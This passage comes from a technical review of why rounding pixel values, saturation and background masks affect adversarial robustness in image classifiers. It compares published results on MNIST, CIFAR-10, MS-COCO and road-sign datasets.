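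A second comparison keeps the number of reachable images almost constant. By the earlier estimate, an attacker with a budget of 2/255 can flip about 48 values in a CIFAR-10 picture rounded to two levels per channel, which gives 2^48 images, close to the MNIST figure. But after retraining on rounded images, the naturally trained network kept 82% of its natural accuracy under attack on MNIST and only 58% on CIFAR-10. The outcome depends on how the network labels the reachable images, which the count does not measure.

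### What the argument assumes about the network

Chen and colleagues connect the count to actual failures by assuming that naturally trained networks are fragile, meaning that almost every image is closely surrounded by pictures that the network assigns to different classes. Rounding groups together all pictures that have the same codeword at every pixel. These groups have to be small to preserve accuracy, so an attacker can reach many of them, and one of them probably has a different label.

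They illustrate this with images of a single pixel. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into 100 intervals whose classes alternate. With ten codewords, each covers about ten intervals, half from each class, so accuracy is no better than guessing. With 100 codewords, one per interval, accuracy is perfect, but a change of 0.01 moves a pixel to the opposite class.

In the example, the classes alternate in the data itself, so no classifier could be robust at a budget of 0.01, with or without rounding. But in a photograph, a person still sees the same dog after a small change, and only the network's prediction alternates. Retraining can change those predictions, so the example doesn't show what a retrained network can do.

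Retraining raised robust accuracy with two-level rounding on CIFAR-10 from 18.05% to 46.44% at 2/255, although the pixels an attacker could flip stayed exactly the same. Adversarial training without any rounding has since reached about 75% at 8/255 on the same continuous pixel values. Photographs can therefore be defended even though their pixel values don't cluster, but the robustness has to come from the network rather than from rounding. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' narrower conclusion that rounding is unlikely to help when the base network has poor robustness.

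Chen and colleagues are less convincing on the gap between training and test pictures after adversarial retraining on CIFAR-10. They suggest that training corrects the labels of the groups around training pictures, while test pictures are surrounded by different groups. But Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found the same gap without rounding. Their network fitted the training set under attack but reached only 47% on test pictures. Groups created by a codebook can't explain that result. A shortage of training images can, and the later gains from large supplies of synthetic images also support that explanation.

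### Why black-and-white data need fewer training images

Schmidt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about MNIST by studying how many training examples a robust classifier needs. They compared two artificial datasets, each with two classes and d numbers per example.

In the Gaussian dataset, each class has a centre, and every example is that centre plus bell-shaped noise, so the values are continuous. In the Bernoulli dataset, every value is −1 or 1. Each class has a typical pattern of these values, and each value in an example is slightly more likely than not to match its class's pattern. Schmidt and colleagues set the noise so that one training example is enough for 99% natural accuracy on either dataset.

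For robust accuracy on the Gaussian data, every learning method needs a number of examples that grows roughly as ε²√d, apart from a logarithmic factor. On the Bernoulli data, linear classifiers also need many more examples, but a classifier that first rounds each value to −1 or 1 still needs only one. Rounding removes any change smaller than 1, which is half the distance between the two values and corresponds to 0.5 on the pixel scale. An attacker can therefore make one dataset much harder to learn than another that is otherwise equally easy, and here the difference arises because the Bernoulli values are discrete.

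They then tried the idea on real images. They replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with two fixed thresholds, ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(x − (1 − ε)), and trained the network on subsets of different sizes. The thresholds greatly reduced the number of training digits needed to reach a given robust accuracy. With natural training, the thresholds gave nearly the best robustness then known at a budget of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, they made no significant difference. The 2023 survey *It Is All About Data* places MNIST closer to the Bernoulli case, and CIFAR-10 and the house numbers of SVHN closer to the Gaussian one.

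This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the codebooks or attacks that Chen and colleagues chose. But photographs are far more complicated than two bell-shaped clouds, and the threshold layer tests a weaker operation than rounding because it lets changes to bright pixels through.

### Codebooks for single images and for patches

The colour plots and Proposition 1 both assume one codebook for the whole dataset. But a dataset could contain every shade even if each picture had only two, because the pair could differ from picture to picture. *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness* (2020) uses this idea in a defence that computes a new codebook for every image. For a constructed variant of MNIST, it proves that the method recovers the original digit after any whole-number change smaller than w/4, where w is a constant of the construction. With a fixed codebook,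 a change of one brightness level can destroy the picture if its colours lie next to a boundary.

The theorem shows that a flat histogram for a whole dataset doesn't rule out useful rounding. But photographs would benefit only if each one had its own well-separated groups of colours. Shadows, curved surfaces and blurred edges produce gradual changes of shade within a single picture, so most photographs probably lack such groups too.

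Chen and colleagues also say that their argument extends to codebooks for patches of several pixels, but they ran no experiments on patches. *Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization* (2023) describes a defence that uses patches. The defence cuts the image into squares of s by s pixels and treats each square as a list of qs² numbers, where q is the number of colour channels. It adds random noise to these lists, sorts them into k clusters and replaces each square with a cluster centre. A second version uses a sliding window.

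Single-pixel histograms can't show whether patches form separate clusters, because patches can be far apart even when they share many of the same shades. But plain patches of sky or wall occur at almost every brightness, forming a continuous range with no gap for a boundary, so the argument should apply at least to them. The certificate is harder to extend because the codebook comes from the attacked image. Changing one patch can move the cluster centres that replace all the others, so listing the options for each patch separately would miss some of the attacker's choices.

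## Making photographs more binary and digits less so

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, tested how much pixel values alone affect robustness. They pushed the pixel values in photographs towards the extremes and made digits greyer, while keeping the pictures recognisable. They then trained a network adversarially on each version of the datasets and measured its robustness.

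### Smoothing and saturation

Ding and colleagues smoothed the MNIST digits. They blurred each digit by replacing every pixel with the average of an s-by-s square, then kept the brighter of the blurred and original values at each pixel. This keeps the strokes at full brightness and adds a grey halo, which widens as s grows. The researchers also made a binarised version with no grey.

For CIFAR-10 they used an operation they call saturation, which acts on each red, green and blue value x separately:

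x̂ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

Here p is the saturation level. At p = 2 the picture is unchanged. Levels below 2 pull pixel values towards mid-grey (0.5), while higher levels push them away from it, towards 0 and 1. At p = 16, for example, a value of 0.60 becomes 0.91. As p grows without limit, the operation becomes binarisation.

Ding and colleagues treated each altered version as a new dataset, so they both trained the networks on altered images and started the attacks from them. They used PGD with the usual budgets, taking 40 steps at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and ten steps at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Both attacks are fairly light, so the robust accuracies below may be somewhat too high.

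### Robust accuracy on the altered images

| CIFAR-10 version | Natural accuracy, naturally trained | Natural accuracy, adversarially trained | Robust accuracy, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (greyer) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| Original (level 2) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| Level 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| Level 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| Level 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
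| Level 64 | 89.6% | 79.5% | 79.3% |
| Binarised | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Robust accuracy rises by 36 points between the original photographs and level 16, while the same network's natural accuracy falls by 5.5 points. (The paper's main text gives 79.7% and 80.0% for level 16, but its detailed results list those figures only for level 256 and full binarisation.) The attack changes 1.6% of the network's predictions at level 16, compared with 56.4% on the original photographs. Nearly all the remaining errors are on pictures that the network misclassifies even without the attack.

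Smoothing has the opposite effect on digits:

| MNIST version | Natural accuracy, naturally trained | Natural accuracy, adversarially trained | Robust accuracy, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binarised | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| Original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| Smoothed, s = 3 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 91.3% |
| Smoothed, s = 5 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| Smoothed, s = 8 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |

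The heaviest smoothing lowers robust accuracy by 12 points but barely affects a naturally trained network's accuracy. Even so, these digits remain far easier to defend at 0.3 than ordinary photographs at 8/255. Grey pixels therefore account for only part of the difference between the datasets.

### The gap that saturation opens at mid-grey

A little arithmetic shows why the gains on CIFAR-10 level off near 80%. The stored values closest to mid-grey are 127 and 128, and saturation drives those two apart:

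- At level 2 they are 0.004 apart.
- At level 4 they become 0.47 and 0.53, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can only just push one past 0.5.
- At level 8 they become 0.37 and 0.63.
- At level 16 they become 0.25 and 0.75, so the gap is 16 times the budget.

From level 8 upwards, rounding the attacked picture to black and white would always recover the same binarised photograph, which is the separability that the codeword argument requires. With this rounding step in front of it, a naturally trained network would keep its full 80.3% accuracy on binarised photographs under any attack within the budget. Adversarially trained networks reached 78.1% to 79.9% on these versions, so they may have learned something close to rounding.

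The drawback seems to be that the adversarially trained networks ignore the shades on either side of the gap. At level 16, a naturally trained network still uses those shades to reach 92.9% accuracy, 13 points more than the adversarially trained one. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to patterns like these, which predict the class well but can be overwritten by small changes.

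Removing background clutter can't explain the gain, because saturation sharpens the background together with the object and leaves both in the picture.

### The same operation after the attack

Saturation is not a defence, because a defender receives the picture after the attacker has changed it. If the defender applies level 16 to every incoming picture, an unaltered pixel with the value 0.52 becomes 0.83. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 can first lower it to 0.489, which saturation then turns into 0.19. The network's input therefore changes by about 0.65, roughly 21 times the attacker's original change.

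Level 16 shrinks small changes to most pixel values and magnifies only changes to values between about 0.45 and 0.55. The attacker can concentrate on pixels in that band.

With two-level rounding, it matters a lot whether the attacker acts before or after the rounding. The CIFAR-10 network that Chen and colleagues adversarially retrained kept 38.32% robust accuracy when the attacker acted before the rounding. Ding and colleagues measured 79.7% when the attacker acted after it. The networks and the number of attack steps also differ, but these differences alone are unlikely to explain the 41-point gap.

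### Other pictures with two values or shifted brightness

Binary pixels also make robustness easier to prove. Ding and colleagues used Wong and Kolter's certification method to train a network on binarised MNIST. The network had 97.65% accuracy on unattacked digits and a provable error of 3.00%, meaning that no attack within the budget could make it misclassify more than 3.00% of the test digits. On the original digits, the same method gave a provable error of 37.70%.

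Rounding restores such digits exactly, so rounding the naturally trained network's inputs would take less work and give a better certificate, with a provable error of 1.5%.

Ding and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiments on Fashion-MNIST, whose clothing images are harder to classify. They compared the original images with versions that a standard edge detector had reduced to thin black-and-white outlines. Natural training reached 92.7% accuracy on the originals and 88.3% on the outlines, which contain less information. With adversarial training, robust accuracy was 65.3% on the originals and 86.6% on the outlines, where natural accuracy was 87.2%. A task can therefore become both harder to learn and easier to defend. As with saturation, the attacker changed the images after they had been processed. An attacker who could alter the photograph before edge detection might create or erase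 whole edges.

Much milder changes also affect robustness. Ding and colleagues replaced each CIFAR-10 value x with x^γ, a common way of adjusting exposure, for γ between 0.6 and 1.4. Naturally trained networks were about equally accurate on all versions, but adversarially trained networks varied widely in both natural and robust accuracy. One likely reason is that a larger γ squeezes dark shades closer together while the perturbation budget stays the same. A robustness score at 8/255 therefore depends partly on the photographs' exposure and processing.

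### Room to perturb

Saturation might help by leaving the attacker less room. The attacker can move a pixel at 0.5 up or down by ε, but can only move a pixel at 0 up. The set of pictures an attacker can reach is a box with one side per pixel value, and moving every value to 0 or 1 halves every side. On average, binarising a CIFAR-10 picture shrinks the box's volume by a factor of about 2^2988.

Ding and colleagues tested this by letting the attacker push values below 0 and above 1, which makes the region the attacker can search the same size for every version. Robust accuracy fell only from 79.7% to 79.4% on binarised CIFAR-10 and did not change on level 16. The largest drop was on binarised MNIST, from 98.1% to 96.1%.

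The explanation also doesn't fit when robust accuracy rises. By level 8, robust accuracy has risen by 35 points, but the box has shrunk by a factor of only 2^123. Between level 16 and full binarisation, the box shrinks by a further factor of 2^2685, but robust accuracy rises by only 0.3 points.

### Image size and the spread of each class

A more general theory links robustness to how widely each class spreads over the space of possible images. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, considered any classifier that assigns a given class to at most half of all possible images. If an attacker has an L2 budget of ε, the probability that a random picture from that class is misclassified or open to attack is at least

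1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere. (The exponent includes a later correction.) If pictures of the class were spread evenly over all possible images, U would be 1, and a change of length 1 would be enough to fool any such classifier on more than 99% of them. U grows as the pictures cluster, and the guarantee weakens. The same formula holds for L∞ limits, but there it is weak. At 8/255 its value is below zero even when U is 1, so it guarantees nothing at the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

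Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved a partial converse in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. A robust classifier can exist only if nearly all the pictures in at least one class lie within a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of pixel values. If this holds for every class and the regions are far enough apart, a robust classifier exists.

Real classes appear to meet the volume condition. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, fitted boxes around classes of seed photographs, food photographs and generated images. The boxes' volumes were so small that the formula above gave no guarantee for any class. The volume estimates are rough because the researchers needed about 30,000 pictures per class and made most of them by altering a much smaller number of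 originals. This probably made the boxes too small.

The number of pixels seems a less likely cause of the gap between digits and photographs. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels. Naturally trained networks became easier to fool, but they proved that the best achievable robustness stays the same if the L2 budget grows in proportion to the picture's width. They then compared 56-by-56-pixel digits, which have 3,136 values, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. The photographs were still far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training, which they attribute to the greater variety within each class of photographs. Saturating CIFAR-10 provides a closer comparison, because it nearly doubles robust accuracy without changing the number of pixels or the subjects.

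Image size may still matter for the networks people actually train. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained separate networks on the same pictures at several resolutions and measured the mean squared change per value needed to fool each network on 90% of the pictures. For one naturally trained classifier on the seed photographs, this change fell from 1.74 millionths at 64 by 64 pixels to 0.17 millionths at 400 by 400. They found the same trend across their datasets, including with adversarially trained networks. They leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks causes it.

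### Distance between classes

Saturation also moves pictures further apart, which might leave more space for a boundary between classes. Ding and colleagues measured this separation by taking each picture's average L2 distance to the nearest 10% of pictures in other classes, then averaging the smallest tenth of those distances within each class. Versions with larger distances were generally more robust.

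They then broke the link with a control. They lowered the contrast of the original and the binarised digits with

x̃ = α(x − 0.5) + 0.5

and chose α so that the distance between classes matched that of the smoothed digits. If distance explained robustness, all three versions in each row below would score about the same.

| Distance between classes | Smoothed digits | Original digits, lower contrast | Binarised digits, lower contrast |
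|---|---|---|---|
| 7.12 | 91.3% (s = 3) | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| 7.01 | 90.3% (s = 4) | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| 6.85 | 89.6% (s = 5) | 94.9% | 98.5% |

The gap between pixel values does fit these results. In the last row, lowering the contrast moves the two pixel values of the binarised digits to 0.105 and 0.895, and an attacker with a budget of 0.3 still can't push either past 0.5. Smoothing leaves the classes equally far apart but adds grey pixels in the middle of the range.

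A different measure of distance leads to the same conclusion. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched each dataset for the two training pictures with different labels that were closest in L∞ distance. For SVHN, they first removed three duplicate or very noisy pictures. If all pictures from different classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that withstands any change smaller than r. It picks the class nearest to the input. An attack smaller than r leaves the picture within r of its own class and further than r from all the others.

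| Dataset | Smallest distance | Half of it (r) | Usual budget | r divided by budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.37 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 | 1.5 |

Yang and colleagues used a smaller budget of 0.1 for MNIST. At the budgets in the table, CIFAR-10 has far more space between its classes than MNIST, yet networks trained on it are far less robust. The distance between classes therefore can't explain why photographs are harder to defend.

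### The gap between training and test pictures

The classifier in that proof is built from every picture that could belong to each class, but a real network is trained on only a sample. Most of the shortfall in robustness on photographs is a gap between training and test pictures. In tests by Yang and colleagues, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached about 93% robust accuracy on training pictures and 43.5% on test pictures. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, reduced such gaps. Adding it to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised robust test accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%.

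Saturation narrows the same gap much further. The figures from Ding and colleagues are:

| CIFAR-10 version | Robust accuracy, training pictures | Robust accuracy, test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.3% | 43.2% |
| Level 4 | 99.7% | 64.0% |
| Level 16 | 99.9% | 79.4% |

The network could already withstand attacks on most of the original training photographs, and saturation mainly helped it do the same on new ones. This agrees with Schmidt and colleagues' earlier finding that robust learning can take far fewer examples when values are black and white.

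A network may fail to learn a robust classifier even when the classes are well separated. *It Is All About Data* describes a proof by Bhattacharjee and colleagues that well-separated classes remove the need for extra training examples, but the proof covers only linear classifiers. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns against assuming that a robust classifier can be learned from data just because one exists and accurate classifiers are easy to learn.

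More training pictures helped on every version of CIFAR-10 that Ding and colleagues tried, with no sign of levelling off, whereas on MNIST the gains stopped by 27,000 digits. Larger networks helped less. On the original photographs, making the network four times as wide raised robust accuracy from 50.4% to 90.3% on the training pictures but lowered it from 45.5% to 43.2% on the test pictures. Binarised digits and binarised photographs needed different numbers of training pictures, although both have only two pixel values. Ding and colleagues concluded that binarisation strongly affects robustness but does not determine every aspect of it.

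## Removing the background with known object masks

MNIST digits also differ from photographs in having an empty black background, which an attacker can change as freely as the strokes. Vaishnavi, Cong and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?* that rounding protects digit classifiers because it turns this background black again. If so, blacking out everything except the object should give photograph classifiers similar protection.

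### Cutting out objects and road signs

A foreground mask marks the pixels that belong to the object. Applying it to an image x gives

F(x)[j, k] = x[j, k] if pixel (j, k) belongs to the object, and 0 otherwise.

The object keeps all its intermediate shades, so the operation involves no rounding. It assumes that the object alone contains enough information for the classifier to recognise it.

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lacked suitable masks, so Vaishnavi and colleagues built two datasets. For the first, they used the outlines annotators had traced in MS-COCO. They cropped a square around each object, blacked out any other objects that overlapped it, and shrank the crop to 32 by 32 pixels. They left out people, who were far too common, and kept the ten most frequent remaining classes, which include chairs, cars, umbrellas and cows. The resulting dataset has 100,000 training and 51,271 test pictures,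 in which the object fills about 56% of the frame.

The second dataset was GTSRB road signs, for which no outlines existed. Vaishnavi and colleagues wrote a program that sampled pixels near the centre of each picture, where the sign usually is, and then searched for the boundary that best separated similar pixels from the rest. The masks kept only about 25% of the pixels. They attributed this to flaws in the program, so the masks probably cut away parts of some signs.

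For each dataset, they trained VGG-19, a standard 19-layer network, on whole pictures and on masked ones, both naturally and adversarially. They attacked every network with ten steps of PGD, with a step size of 2/255 and a total limit of 8/255. On masked pictures, the attacker could change only the object.

That limit gives the defender no extra help, because a fixed mask would erase any change to the background anyway. Taking the mask from the unaltered picture does help, because a real defender would have to find the object in a picture that may already have been attacked. Vaishnavi and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on what masks can contribute. The robust accuracies may also be too high because ten steps is a light attack.

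### Robust accuracy with and without the background

The columns headed "kept" give robust accuracy as a share of the same network's natural accuracy.

| Training and input | MS-COCO natural | MS-COCO robust | Kept | GTSRB natural | GTSRB robust | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, whole picture | 79.46% | 2.28% | 3% | 98.04% | 18.69% | 19% |
| Natural, object only | 81.64% | 3.01% | 4% | 98.04% | 38.38% | 39% |
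| Adversarial, whole picture | 61.51% | 30.80% | 50% | 89.54% | 55.25% | 62% |
| Adversarial, object only | 72.92% | 53.62% | 74% | 91.20% | 64.57% | 71% |

The paper's conclusion lists gains for adversarial training of 21.8 points on MS-COCO and 1.7 on GTSRB, but its table and discussion of the results both give 22.82 and 9.32. The 1.7 is close to the rise in *natural* accuracy on GTSRB, from 89.54% to 91.20%, so it may have come from the wrong column.

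With natural training, masks double robust accuracy on road signs but barely change it on MS-COCO. With adversarial training, they help on both datasets, and more on MS-COCO.

Part of the MS-COCO gain comes from recognising more unaltered pictures. The unmasked network kept 50% of its natural accuracy under attack. If the masked network had kept only the same share, its robust accuracy would have been 36.5%. By this estimate, higher natural accuracy accounts for about six of the 23 points, and better resistance to the attack for about 17. On GTSRB, natural accuracy accounts for one point and resistance for eight.

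Adversarial training also lowers natural accuracy less on masked pictures than on whole ones. On MS-COCO, the drop is nine points instead of 18.

The 30.80% accuracy on whole pictures is weaker than it looks, because about 22% of the MS-COCO test pictures show chairs. A program that always answered "chair" would be about 22% accurate under any attack, and the adversarially trained network did only nine points better until the masks removed the background.

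The unmasked road-sign network was also fairly weak to begin with. Chen and colleagues trained one on a set without the darkest pictures, and it was ten points more robust at the same budget than even the masked network here. Rounding barely helped that stronger network, and masks might also add less to it than the 9.3 points they added here.

### The outline as extra information

Blacking out the background also adds the object's exact outline to the picture. An attacker who can change the object's pixels by only 8/255 can't blur its edge against pure black unless the object is very dark. People who could see what each object was drew the outlines in MS-COCO. Even at 32 by 32 pixels, the silhouette of an umbrella or a motorcycle may be enough to identify it.

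This might explain why masks raised natural accuracy on MS-COCO by 11 points with adversarial training but by only two with natural training. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on faint texture, which an attacker can overwrite, so a clean silhouette helps the network more. The 43 classes of road signs in GTSRB share only a few shapes, so the outline should help less there, and masks raised natural accuracy by less than two points.

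Vaishnavi and colleagues didn't test for this. A network trained on plain white silhouettes would show how much of the 53.62% the outline can account for. If it can account for most of it, we learn little about background clutter from the experiment, because the defender has in effect given the classifier a second, black-and-white picture that the attacker can't change.

In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) separated some of these effects with a smaller test on the same ten MS-COCO classes. He used each picture as a whole photograph, as a crop along the object's bounding box, and as the object cut out on a dark background. The box covered about a third of the photograph, and the object about 58% of the box. For each kind of input, he fine-tuned a ResNet-18 (a standard 18-layer network) pre-trained on ImageNet, using 700 pictures for training and 300 for testing.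 Natural accuracy was 66.9% on whole photographs, 78% on crops and 80.3% on cut-out objects.

Borji then attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method and with five steps of PGD. The network trained on cut-out objects was the most robust, and its lead grew with the size of the allowed perturbation. These attacks could also change the black background. When Borji deleted those changes, the network's robustness rose further. So a plain background seems to make a network more robust even when the attacker can alter it, and more so when the attacker can't.

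The crop and cut-out object networks make the most useful comparison because they have similar natural accuracy. The whole-photograph network is at least 11 points less accurate than both, which accounts for some of its lower robustness. But both attacks were weak, and none of the networks had adversarial training. Vaishnavi and colleagues tested a naturally trained network on masked MS-COCO pictures, and it was only 3.01% accurate under ten steps of PGD. A stronger attack would therefore probably remove most of the robustness that Borji measured at similar budgets.

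### Fewer pixels to attack

Vaishnavi and colleagues suggested another reason why masks help, which is that the attacker has fewer numbers to change. They took this idea from Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. For a small L∞ budget, the largest increase in the loss that an attacker can cause is roughly

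ε · ( |∂L/∂x₁| + |∂L/∂x₂| + … + |∂L/∂x_d| )

because the attacker moves each of the d inputs by ε in whichever direction does harm, and all the effects add up.

Now take a single unit connected to all d inputs. Before training, programmers usually set its weights at random with a typical size of 1/√d, which keeps the unit's output at about the same scale however many inputs it has. Random changes to the inputs would largely cancel out. The attacker's changes don't cancel, so their total effect is about

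ε · d · (1/√d) = ε√d

and vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same rule holds for almost any untrained network built from fully connected or convolutional layers. They blame the networks for this, not the images. A sharper photograph contains more information about its subject, so higher resolution ought to make classification more robust.

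The masks can be used to test the rule. If the object fills a share f of the picture, masking the background leaves the attacker with fd inputs instead of d. If the network enlarges its weights to make up for the missing inputs, this multiplies the attack's effect by √f. That factor is about 0.75 on MS-COCO (f = 0.56), which is like cutting the budget from 8/255 to 6/255, and 0.5 on GTSRB (f = 0.25), which is like cutting it to 4/255. If the weights stay the same, the factor is f itself, and the equivalent budgets are 4.5/255 and 2/255. Under either assumption, masking should help more on GTSRB's road signs than on MS-COCO.

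| Dataset | Share of pixels kept | Equivalent budget | Gain, natural training | Gain, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | 56% | 4.5/255 to 6/255 | 0.73 points | 22.82 points |
| GTSRB | 25% | 2/255 to 4/255 | 19.69 points | 9.32 points |

The results for naturally trained networks fit the prediction. The gain on MS-COCO is tiny, as expected, because Chen and colleagues found that a perturbation of only 2/255 reduced a naturally trained CIFAR-10 network to 4.20% accuracy. A cut from 8/255 to 4.5/255 would still leave such a network with very low accuracy.

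Adversarial training reverses the order, so the number of inputs can't be the main reason for the gains there. The theory gives a reason to expect this. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 by 32 pixels to as much as 256 by 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds inputs but no information. They trained a separate network for each size, all with the same number of parameters. After natural training, vulnerability grew with √d, as predicted. As they strengthened adversarial training, this growth slowed and then stopped. At that point the networks had the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at every size, as if they had first shrunk the pictures back to 32 by 32.

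That experiment used a budget of 0.08% of the pixel range, or about 0.2/255, so its result may not hold at 8/255. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found that larger pictures were easier to attack even with adversarial training. The two results may differ because one set of pictures gained only copied pixels and the other gained real detail, or because the training differed in strength.

Extra inputs can even help. On a 12-class set of about 80,000 ImageNet pictures, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues got much better trade-offs by adversarially training on the original 256-by-256 versions than on smaller copies. Discarding pixels helps only if they contribute little to recognising the object.

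Cropping provides a further check because it changes the content of the picture without changing the number of inputs. Borji attacked networks trained on ImageNet using photographs from ObjectNet, a collection of household objects in cluttered rooms and at odd angles. He gave the networks either the whole scene or the object's bounding box, both resized to 224 by 224 pixels. Under the fast gradient sign method at 8/255, a 152-layer network correctly classified 1.15% of whole scenes and 6.64% of boxes. At 2/255, it correctly classified 2.39% and 10.62%. Accuracy without an attack was also 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes, which may explain much of the difference.

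The large gain on MS-COCO with adversarial training may come from the outline or from reduced overfitting. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that networks are much more sensitive to small changes in test pictures than in training pictures, and that this gap grows with picture size. A blacked-out pixel is the same in every picture, so a network can't memorise anything from it. MS-COCO objects appear in a wide variety of rooms and landscapes, and removing these may make robust behaviour easier to learn from 100,000 examples.

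### Digits on cluttered backgrounds

Rounding treats each pixel separately and has no information about which pixels belong to the object. Whether it can clean the background therefore depends on the background's pixel values, not on how plain it is. Two imaginary variants of MNIST illustrate this problem for the background hypothesis. In one, the digit lies on a cluttered background of randomly arranged pure black and pure white pixels, and rounding would undo every change of up to 0.3. In the other, the digit is white on a plain grey background with a brightness of 0.49, and an attacker could make any part of the background white after rounding by raising its pixels by 0.01.

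The existing tests on digits with real clutter don't settle the matter. In *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Borji (2020) placed MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing on white noise and attacked the pictures with the fast gradient sign method. The networks did badly on the noisy pictures and became much more robust once he removed the background. In the 2021 paper, he trained networks on such pictures and found a similar benefit for both datasets. An attacker evidently gains a lot from being able to change the background. But Borji calls this result an upper bound because it assumes that a defender can find the object reliably. The attack also took only one step.

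In the same experiment, reducing the cut-out digits to thin edge lines gave almost perfect robustness, more than removing the background alone. An edge picture has only two pixel values, so we would expect this extra gain if separated pixel values also matter. But part of the gain may not be real, because the edge detector has no usable gradient and a one-step attack tests it poorly.

MNIST-back-image, a public variant of MNIST, has patches of black-and-white photographs behind the digits. In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018) rounded these pictures to two values and fed them to a binarised neural network. They checked the network exactly with a solver, as Jia and Rinard later did. Natural accuracy was 70%, compared with 95.7% on plain MNIST. They picked 200 of the correctly classified digits and gave the solver five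 minutes for each.

| Budget | Proved robust | Proved vulnerable | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 138 | 53 | 9 |
| 3/255 | 21 | 98 | 81 |
| 5/255 | 4 | 112 | 84 |

At 5/255, a fifteenth of the usual MNIST budget, at least 56% of the cluttered digits were vulnerable to attack. Chen and colleagues had certified 97.43% of plain digits at the larger budget of 0.05. But Narodytska and colleagues report that cluttered digits were harder to attack than plain or rotated ones, so this gap is not enough to conclude that the clutter destroyed rounding's protection.

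The likely reason is the cutoff their network uses for rounding. The network first rescales the pixels using averages and other constants learned in training, then takes the sign of the result, so the cutoff need not be near 0.5. For pixels that are usually black, it may be just above black, where a change of one or two brightness levels would cross it. If so, the plain digits lost their protection because the cutoff was too close to black, which fits the clustering explanation well and has little to do with backgrounds. A clean test would use a fixed cutoff of 0.5 on both kinds of digit, with a network that recognises both about equally well.

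### How far the background explains rounding

Classifiers rely on backgrounds. *Noise or Signal* (2020) reports that adversarially chosen backgrounds can fool ImageNet models on 87.5% of pictures, although newer models used the object more effectively. This attack replaces the whole background, a far larger change than 8/255. The paper also notes that a background can provide useful context when the object is blurred, and a mask removes that context.

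*Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) makes the same conjecture as Vaishnavi and colleagues about the uniform background of MNIST. In its test on CIFAR-10, white backgrounds raised robust accuracy from 26.2% to 40.3% and hardly affected natural predictions. But white and black are the two ends of the pixel scale, so masking the background with either one removes clutter and intermediate shades at the same time.

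Two datasets separate these properties better. Fashion-MNIST has a plain black background that rounding restores as reliably as on MNIST, but rounding gives far less protection there because the shades within the clothing remain exposed. In the saturated CIFAR-10 pictures of Ding and colleagues, saturation pushes pixel values toward the extremes but leaves the background clutter in place, and adversarially trained networks become much more robust. A plain background is therefore not enough to make rounding work, and networks can become more robust without one.

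The learned thresholds on MNIST give the hypothesis some support, because they mainly protect the dark background, much as a mask would. But fixed thresholds worked well for Schmidt and colleagues and failed for Mądry and colleagues, so cleaning a digit's background isn't enough to reliably protect a network.

Even though masking always gives it a perfectly clean background, the naturally trained MS-COCO network has a robust accuracy of only 3.01% at 8/255. Rounding gives a naturally trained digit network about 75% at a budget nearly ten times as large. MS-COCO objects do fill much more of the frame than digits do, so the attacker has more pixels to change. But the road-sign masks keep only 25% of the pixels, not far above the roughly 18% of MNIST pixels that are not close to black, and robust accuracy on the masked signs is still only 38.38% with natural training. Masking removes only the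 changes to the background, while rounding on MNIST also removes most changes to the digit itself.

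## Masks that must be computed from the attacked image

Unlike Vaishnavi and colleagues, a deployed classifier has to compute its mask from x′, the picture that the attacker may have changed. If M is the program that finds the object and f is the classifier, the defended system computes

f( M(x′) ⊙ x′ )

where M gives 1 for each object pixel and 0 for every other pixel, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker's picture appears twice in this formula, so the attacker can aim at the mask, at the classifier or at both.

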